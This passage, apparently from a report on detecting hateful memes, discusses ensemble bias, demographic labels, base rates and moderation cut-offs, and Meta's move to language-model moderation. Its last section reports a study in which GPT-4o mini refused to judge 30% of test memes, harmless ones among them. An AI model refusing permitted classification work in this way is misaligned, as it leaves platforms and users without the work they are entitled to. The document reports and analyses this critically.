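The competition ranked entries by a single AUROC over all memes, which does not measure whether an ensemble treats groups more evenly than its members do, and the bias tests described above examined only single models. Part of the effect can still be calculated, because an ensemble that averages its members' scores overrates a group by the average of their errors on that group. If five models each overrated a different group by 0.10 and no other group, the ensemble would overrate each of those groups by 0.02, but if all five overrated the same group by 0.10, the ensemble would too.

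In the second case, averaging can widen the relative gap. Suppose harmless memes score 0.35 on average, harmless memes about one group score 0.45, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging five models whose errors correlate at 0.5 leaves 60% of the variance, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.116.

| | Harmless memes flagged at a cut-off of 0.5 | Harmless memes about the group flagged | Ratio |
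|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16% | 37% | 2.3 |
| Five models averaged | 10% | 33% | 3.4 |

Every group gains a little here, but the group whose memes are scored too high gains the least in proportion. If its harmless memes had averaged 0.55, above the cut-off, the ensemble would have flagged more of them than a single model would.

Which case applies depends on how much bias the models share. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that they share some biases but not others, since VisualBERT and ViLBERT both link men and women with stereotypical occupations but differ on the angry Black woman stereotype. Fine-tuning probably makes the models more alike, because all the entrants used the same 8,500 memes. If most of a classifier's bias comes from its fine-tuning data, models fine-tuned on the same memes share it, whatever their architecture.

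The FBHM results fit this pattern among newer models. Qwen-3 and OpenAI's two smaller models raised the same kinds of false alarm, even though they come from different companies. Combining such models would not remove those errors.

### The dispute over race and gender labels

The winning entry fed race and gender labels from a face classifier into VL-BERT as extra words. Zhu's reasons for adding them are that almost half of the hateful memes concern race or ethnicity and that a few thousand examples are too few for a pretrained transformer to learn to identify race.

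The argument for demographic labels is that hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, so a system that cannot detect the group cannot recognise the attack. In Zhu's example, a caption naming a washing machine is hateful on a picture of a woman and harmless on almost anything else. Leaving out the labels does not prevent a classifier from picking up on gender. VisualBERT had no such labels, and its attention heads still linked "dishwasher" to the woman in the picture. Explicit labels at least let a developer see what information the model received.

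However, a face is poor evidence of a person's race or gender. Garcia and colleagues asked three people to assign ethnicities using the categories of FairFace, the classifier that Zhu used, and all three agreed on only 51% of the people shown. For gender, they agreed on 92.5%. Even when annotators agree, they may be wrong about how the person identifies, so Srinivasan and Bisk used only photographs of people who had stated their own gender. When a program labels each face with a single race, the transformer processes that uncertain guess like any other word.

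Many hateful memes attack a religion, and others attack disabled people, immigrants or gay people. A race and gender classifier cannot identify these groups. A platform would also have to guess the race of every visible face in every upload to improve its decisions on some uploads. Using the labels as inputs also means that fine-tuning can teach the model to treat a label itself as a sign of hate, as apparently happened with the word "Islamic".

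The measured benefit does not settle the matter, because Zhu tested the labels only together with the names of people and things, and they added only 0.01 AUROC in the later reconstruction of the model. A fair comparison would require training the same model with and without the labels and reporting misses and false alarms for each group. If the labels reduced both, the remaining objections would be privacy and the wrongness of guessing. If they raised false alarms for the groups they name, they would harm the people they are meant to protect.

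Group labels seem easier to defend when they are used only to measure gaps between groups. Measuring a gap requires knowing which memes concern which group, and Garcia and colleagues make the same point about auditing datasets. People can label a test sample and record their uncertainty, and the deployed classifier need never receive the labels. However, one obvious correction, a separate cut-off for each group, requires knowing the group at the moment of decision.

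### Mitigation and its cost

Cabello and colleagues tried to reduce bias by giving models one more pass of pretraining on captions with gender-neutral wording, so that "A woman walking her dog" becomes "A person walking their dog". They raised the share of neutral captions gradually from 15% to 100%, because an abrupt change might have made the model forget what it had learned. This reduced the differences between groups on question answering and retrieval for most of the models, without a significant loss in performance. The method would be risky for memes, because a model that has learned to treat "woman" and "person" as interchangeable is less able to notice that a joke about dishwashers is about women. Cabello and colleagues did not test any task of that kind.

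Bias can also be addressed earlier, by cleaning the data. Hirota and colleagues propose screening out questions that a picture cannot answer, giving annotators ethical instructions and letting users report bad examples. These steps target harmful examples but do not correct the numerical imbalance. Ross and colleagues note that balancing the numbers may not be enough either, citing earlier work in which models trained on balanced images remained biased.

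The steering vectors of Bhaskar and colleagues have the best-documented loss in detection performance of any method tried on memes. Each of the 50 templates used to train the vectors appears once for every group, so a group's name does not help predict the label. The table shows macro-F1 before and after steering for three models without other fine-tuning.

| Model | FBHM | Facebook AI's test memes | MAMI |
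|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 46.0 → 72.8 | 68.3 → 69.8 | 78.6 → 77.4 |
| Pixtral | 41.5 → 58.1 | 58.7 → 68.6 | 63.8 → 80.7 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 46.8 → 52.5 | 64.9 → 67.3 | 74.1 → 67.8 |

Bhaskar and colleagues describe performance on the older collections as preserved, which is fair for Facebook AI's memes. InternVL-3.5, however, lost more on misogynous memes than it gained on FBHM. The researchers also chose the steering strength separately for each collection, using labelled memes from that collection. A platform receives all kinds of memes in one stream and would have to pick a single strength or first sort the memes by kind. Steering also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so a platform that rents a closed model through an interface cannot use it.

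## Using such models in content moderation

In the test set that decided the competition, 37.5% of the memes were hateful. The share on a platform is hundreds of times smaller, so a classifier that does well on the test set may be wrong about nearly every post it flags.

### When hateful posts are rare

Take an imaginary classifier that catches 70% of hateful memes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. This is generous, since under the bell-curve assumption used earlier it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, and the best system described above reached 0.87 on Facebook AI's memes. On the unseen test set it flags 525 of the 750 hateful memes and 125 of the 1,250 harmless ones, so 81% of its flags are right. This share is the classifier's precision. If π is the prevalence, t the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless posts that it flags, then

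precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The classifier's t and f stay the same in each row below, and only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts in a million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 375,000 | 262,500 | 62,500 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 700 | 99,900 | 0.7% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 140 | 99,980 | 0.14% |

The second row is close to the first figure that Facebook published. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) put the prevalence at 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020. Facebook had sampled the content people saw and sent it to reviewers in different languages and regions. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) gave 0.07% to 0.08% for the next quarter. The third row matches Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide*, which shows a steady rate of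 about 2 views in 10,000 from early 2022 to the third quarter of 2023.

Whether the prevalence of hateful conduct has risen since then is disputed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a jump in racist and gendered abuse. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman as replying that prevalence did not rise during 2025. Both could be right, because abuse aimed at a few people can grow a great deal without changing the average over all views.

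These percentages do not directly measure how often a classifier encounters hateful posts. Facebook counts views, so a hateful post that a million people see counts a million times, while a classifier has to judge it once. Posts that Facebook removes before anyone sees them are not counted, which makes the share among uploads somewhat higher. The figures also cover all content, and the share among memes may differ.

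The 10% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. Many of the harmless test memes are confounders, built to resemble hateful ones, whereas ordinary posts such as holiday photographs are easier to recognize as harmless. If the classifier flagged only 0.1% of harmless posts and still caught 70% of hateful ones, 41% of its flags would be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%. However, the 70% seems optimistic because performance drops on memes from other sources.

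*Beyond Hate*, the 2026 study of meme labels, reports measured error rates that can be used in the same calculation. The last two columns assume a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Model | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged | Correct flags in a million | Wrong flags in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no fine-tuning | 17% | 22% | 830 | 220,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 58% | 4% | 420 | 40,000 |
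| LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | 75% | 1% | 250 | 10,000 |

In *Beyond Hate*, the team treats the difference between the two error rates as a bias and prefers models in which it is small. That makes sense on a test set. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, one more percentage point of misses means 10 more hateful posts left up per million, while one more point of false alarms means 9,990 more harmless posts flagged. When the team trained Qwen on finer labels, its misses fell from 58% to 36% and its false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. On a platform, that would bring about 230 extra wrong flags for every extra hateful post caught. (The comparison is a little loose, because the second pair of rates concerns intolerant memes, a slightly different target.)

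### Removal, review and the cut-off

The harm from a wrong flag depends on whether the platform removes flagged posts automatically or queues them for a person to judge.

In Facebook's first years of proactive detection, its review teams decided whether to remove posts. In the spring of 2019, it began letting its systems remove posts automatically "in some limited cases", according to Facebook's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020). Its systems also compared new posts with images and strings of text that it had already removed as hate speech. Low prevalence is much less of a problem for such matching, because an exact copy of a removed meme is rarely harmless, but matching cannot find new memes. For other posts, AI often acted on straightforward cases and reviewers received the ones that depended on context, according to Kantor.

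Suppose that wrongly removing a post does harm R, and leaving a hateful post up does harm M. If a post is hateful with probability p, removing it costs (1 − p)R on average and leaving it costs pM. Removal is the better choice when

p > R / (R + M)

A reliable human reviewer prevents both wrongful removals and missed attacks, but reviewing takes time. If a wrongful removal does harm R = 9, a missed attack does harm M = 1, and the reviewer's time counts as 0.2 on the same scale, the platform should leave posts up when p, the probability that a post is hateful, is below 0.2, remove them when p is above about 0.98, and send the rest to reviewers. These numbers are invented, and a platform that considered missed attacks worse than wrongful removals would get different cut-offs. Setting the cut-offs requires some such judgement about harm, which AUROC does not include.

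A fine-tuned model's score is also not the p of this formula, because 36% of the memes it was trained on were hateful, and the share on a platform is far lower. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix, adjusting them to a platform where 0.1% of posts are hateful would mean multiplying the odds by (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.36 / 0.64), or about 0.0018. A score of 0.9 then means a probability of 1.6%, a score of 0.99 means 15%, and 0.999 means 64%. Reaching 98% would take a score of about 0.99996. A test set of 2,000 memes is too small to show whether scores that extreme are reliable.

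Two models can also have the same AUROC but suit different tasks. Suppose model A ranks 40% of the hateful memes above every harmless one and orders the remaining memes at random. Its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Model B ranks 40% of the harmless memes below every hateful one and orders the rest at random, which also gives 0.70. A platform could use A to remove 40% of the hateful memes without removing any harmless ones. It could not safely remove any memes with B, but its reviewers could skip 40% of the harmless memes without missing any hateful ones.

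The performance of the competition's winner (AUROC 0.845) at strict cut-offs can only be estimated with the bell-curve assumption. The table again uses a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts caught | Correct flags in a million | Wrong flags in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 560 | 99,900 |
| 1% | 19% | 190 | 9,990 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 49 | 999 |

Even the strictest of these settings would be indefensible for automatic removal, because it would wrongly remove about twenty posts for each one it removed correctly. It would be quite useful for a review queue, since reviewers who checked the 1,048 posts it flags would find 49 hateful ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size.

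According to Kantor, Facebook ordered its queue by virality and severity as well as the likelihood of a violation. Virality matters if the aim is to reduce views of hate speech. A post with a 2% chance of being hateful and 100,000 expected views accounts for 2,000 expected hateful views, while a post with a 50% chance and 100 expected views accounts for 50.

A platform's published rates can also make its classifiers look more effective than they are. In late 2020 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, AI had found 94.7% before any user reported it. This proactive rate leaves out hateful posts that were never removed. If a platform hosts 100,000 hateful posts and removes 20,000, of which it found 19,000 by itself, its proactive rate is 95% even though 80,000 hateful posts are still online.

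### The cost of running an ensemble

The winning entries were built for 2,000 memes, and three of them ran between 15 and 27 trained models on each meme. All the winning entries also need region features from an object detector, and Muennighoff's would need to run the detector several times per image because its models used different sets of boxes. Zhu's entry sent each picture to a Google service to get the names of people and things. On a platform, this would add fees and delay and pass users' pictures to another company.

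Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions hundreds of billions of pieces of content per quarter on Facebook and Instagram. As a rough illustration, if the number is 200 billion and a transformer of this size needs 10 milliseconds of graphics processor time per item, one model would keep about 250 processors busy around the clock and 27 models would keep about 6,800 busy, not counting the detector. Most of this content is not memes, so the actual numbers would be smaller, but the ratio of 27 to 1 would remain.

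A platform can avoid much of the computation a 27-model ensemble requires by running a single model on every post and the ensemble only on doubtful ones. If 2% of posts go on to the ensemble, posts pass through 1.54 models on average.

Distilling the ensemble into a single model is the other way to reduce running costs. The single model is trained with the ensemble's average score in place of the official label, so its cross-entropy loss is smallest when it gives the same score. A score of 0.43 marks a meme as a close case, whereas the official label would mark it only as "hateful" or "harmless". People don't need to label the memes, and a platform has an almost unlimited supply of unlabelled ones. If the single model kept the same share of the gain as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, about 0.8 points of Muennighoff's 1.9-point gain would remain. Distillation also passes on any errors the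 ensemble's members share, including those about particular groups.

Facebook's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) reports that the largest transformers were not efficient enough to run at scale in near real time. Facebook therefore used Linformer, a transformer that compresses the keys and values to a fixed length, so that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Linformer would save little computation on a meme of 50 vectors. Facebook paired it with the Reinforced Integrity Optimizer, which picks training examples from live data and concentrates on violations that the models in use had missed.

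Before the competition began, Facebook already had a system, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), in production for posts that combine text and pictures. Most of the company's earlier classifiers analyzed each part of a post separately, according to Facebook's *Community Standards report* (2019). WPIE produced one representation of the whole post and was pretrained on dozens of kinds of violation. It also used far more information than the competition's entrants had. VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content* lists comments, user profiles, interactions between users and context from the web among its inputs. A moderator who can see who posted a meme and how people replied has an easier task than a model with only the picture and its caption.

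There appears to be no public evidence that Facebook or any other platform deployed the winning ensembles. When Facebook (2021) explained its progress two months after the competition, it credited Linformer and the Reinforced Integrity Optimizer. The competition's stated aim was to encourage research, and Facebook AI called the real challenge "far from solved" when it announced the winners.

### One label and a written policy

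Platforms enforce written policies, but Facebook AI's dataset labels each meme only as hateful or not. In *Beyond Hate*, three annotators relabelled 2,030 of these memes separately for incivility and intolerance. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude or dismissive. It is intolerant if its content threatens pluralism, for instance through prejudice, calls for segregation or stereotypes that disqualify a group. Half of the memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant.

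The official hatefulness label agrees with the intolerance label on 89% of the memes, but the agreement depends on the target. Facebook AI's annotators labelled 92% of the racist memes hateful and only 35% of the 63 that expressed political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents. Their definition of hate does not protect political opinion. A platform that also bans calls to eliminate opponents would have to train its classifier on different labels, and one that tolerates rudeness would want tone labelled separately from content.

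Separate labels for incivility and intolerance also helped the models. Qwen's accuracy on the official label rose from 77% to 82% after training on both sets of labels, although the new ones covered only about a fifth of the memes. However, the new labels are not easy to apply consistently, even with written definitions. The two expert annotators agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance), but the third, a trained non-expert, agreed with them only moderately (0.37 to 0.42).

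Policies also change, which leaves existing labels out of date. Kantor reports that by late 2020 Facebook had extended its rules to cover Holocaust denial, depictions of blackface and the stereotype that Jewish people control the world. A classifier with a fixed output layer needs new examples after every such revision. A large multimodal model can receive the new wording in its prompt, but it may not apply it correctly.

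### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside review firms. According to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta had trained the models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals.

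Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than current methods. The company reported early results for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but none for hate speech. For sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much content as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

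Meta later reported that, in tests, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. These figures are averages, so the systems could still do worse than people in some languages, and Meta has not published the underlying error rates. For example, suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of posts are in English. If the systems make 20% fewer mistakes than people in English and 50% more in all other languages, they make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13).

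*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken After Moving to Human* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report of 25 November in which Meta staff complain that the company's moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. The employees also said that some moderation teams are down to half their former size and that users have a harder time getting mistakes corrected. Meta rejects the criticism and points to its test results and its appeals process. In March it had promised to extend coverage from about 80 languages to those of 98% of people online and to improve its systems' grasp of regional slang. Neither side has published data that would settle the matter. The employees' accounts are anecdotal, but they come from people who see the errors, and Meta's average test results don't contradict them.

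Users also complain that whole accounts are wrongly banned. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers that lost its accounts and had its appeal rejected by an automated system. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review of appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had made the bans in the five cases that the New York Times raised, so these cases are weak evidence about the new models. They are still hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision when users appeal against a disabled account.

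Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision across all removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. This is far higher than the hypothetical classifier's 0.7%, as expected, since Meta's process combines strict cut-offs, matching and human review and covers violations that are easier to detect than hateful memes. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That ceiling still allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts, and there are hundreds of billions of posts per quarter.

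Precision does not measure how much hateful content a platform leaves up. After Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, its wrongful removals fell by half, and total removals, including those of hateful content, fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If a platform removes half as much with the same precision, it makes half as many wrongful removals even though its judgement has not improved. Social Media Today makes the same point about Meta's numbers and notes a marked fall in the hateful content that Meta's systems found before users reported it.

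In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomes the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less distressing work for reviewers. It also warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are common in hateful memes. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's system and has asked for evidence on how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, including on images.

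### When the model refuses to answer

General-purpose models may refuse to judge a meme at all, a problem the classifiers of 2020 did not have. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse the picture, the text and their combination in 500 of Facebook AI's training memes before giving a verdict on each. It refused 144 of the 487 memes with usable results, or 30%.

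To find out why, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the pictures of those 144 memes again without the text. The model refused 72 of them and described the other 72. They conclude that separate filters for pictures and text block a meme before the model can assess their combined meaning. The blocked pictures included a photograph of Hitler and a popular, harmless meme format with a laughing Leonardo DiCaprio. The model also gave no verdict on a harmless joke about India since independence, although it accepted the picture.

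The evidence for a picture filter is fairly direct. The evidence for a text filter is weaker because the text was never sent alone, so a refusal caused by the combination of text and picture would count as a text refusal. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a separate filter from a refusal the model learned in training. The 30% figure is specific to one older model and to a collection rich in slurs and hateful imagery, and ordinary posts would trigger far fewer refusals.

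A platform still has to decide what to do with memes that the model refuses to classify. If it removes them, it loses harmless ones such as the DiCaprio joke, and if it leaves them up, many of the most openly hateful memes stay too. Sending them to reviewers is safer but uses up the labour that the model was supposed to save. Selvanayagam and Kurti propose running light checks on the text and the picture separately first, approving what is obviously safe and passing uncertain cases to the full model. That would stop the filters from blocking harmless jokes, but it could also approve the kind of hateful meme that Facebook AI built its dataset around, because a sentence about how someone smells and a photograph of a skunk each look safe when checked separately.
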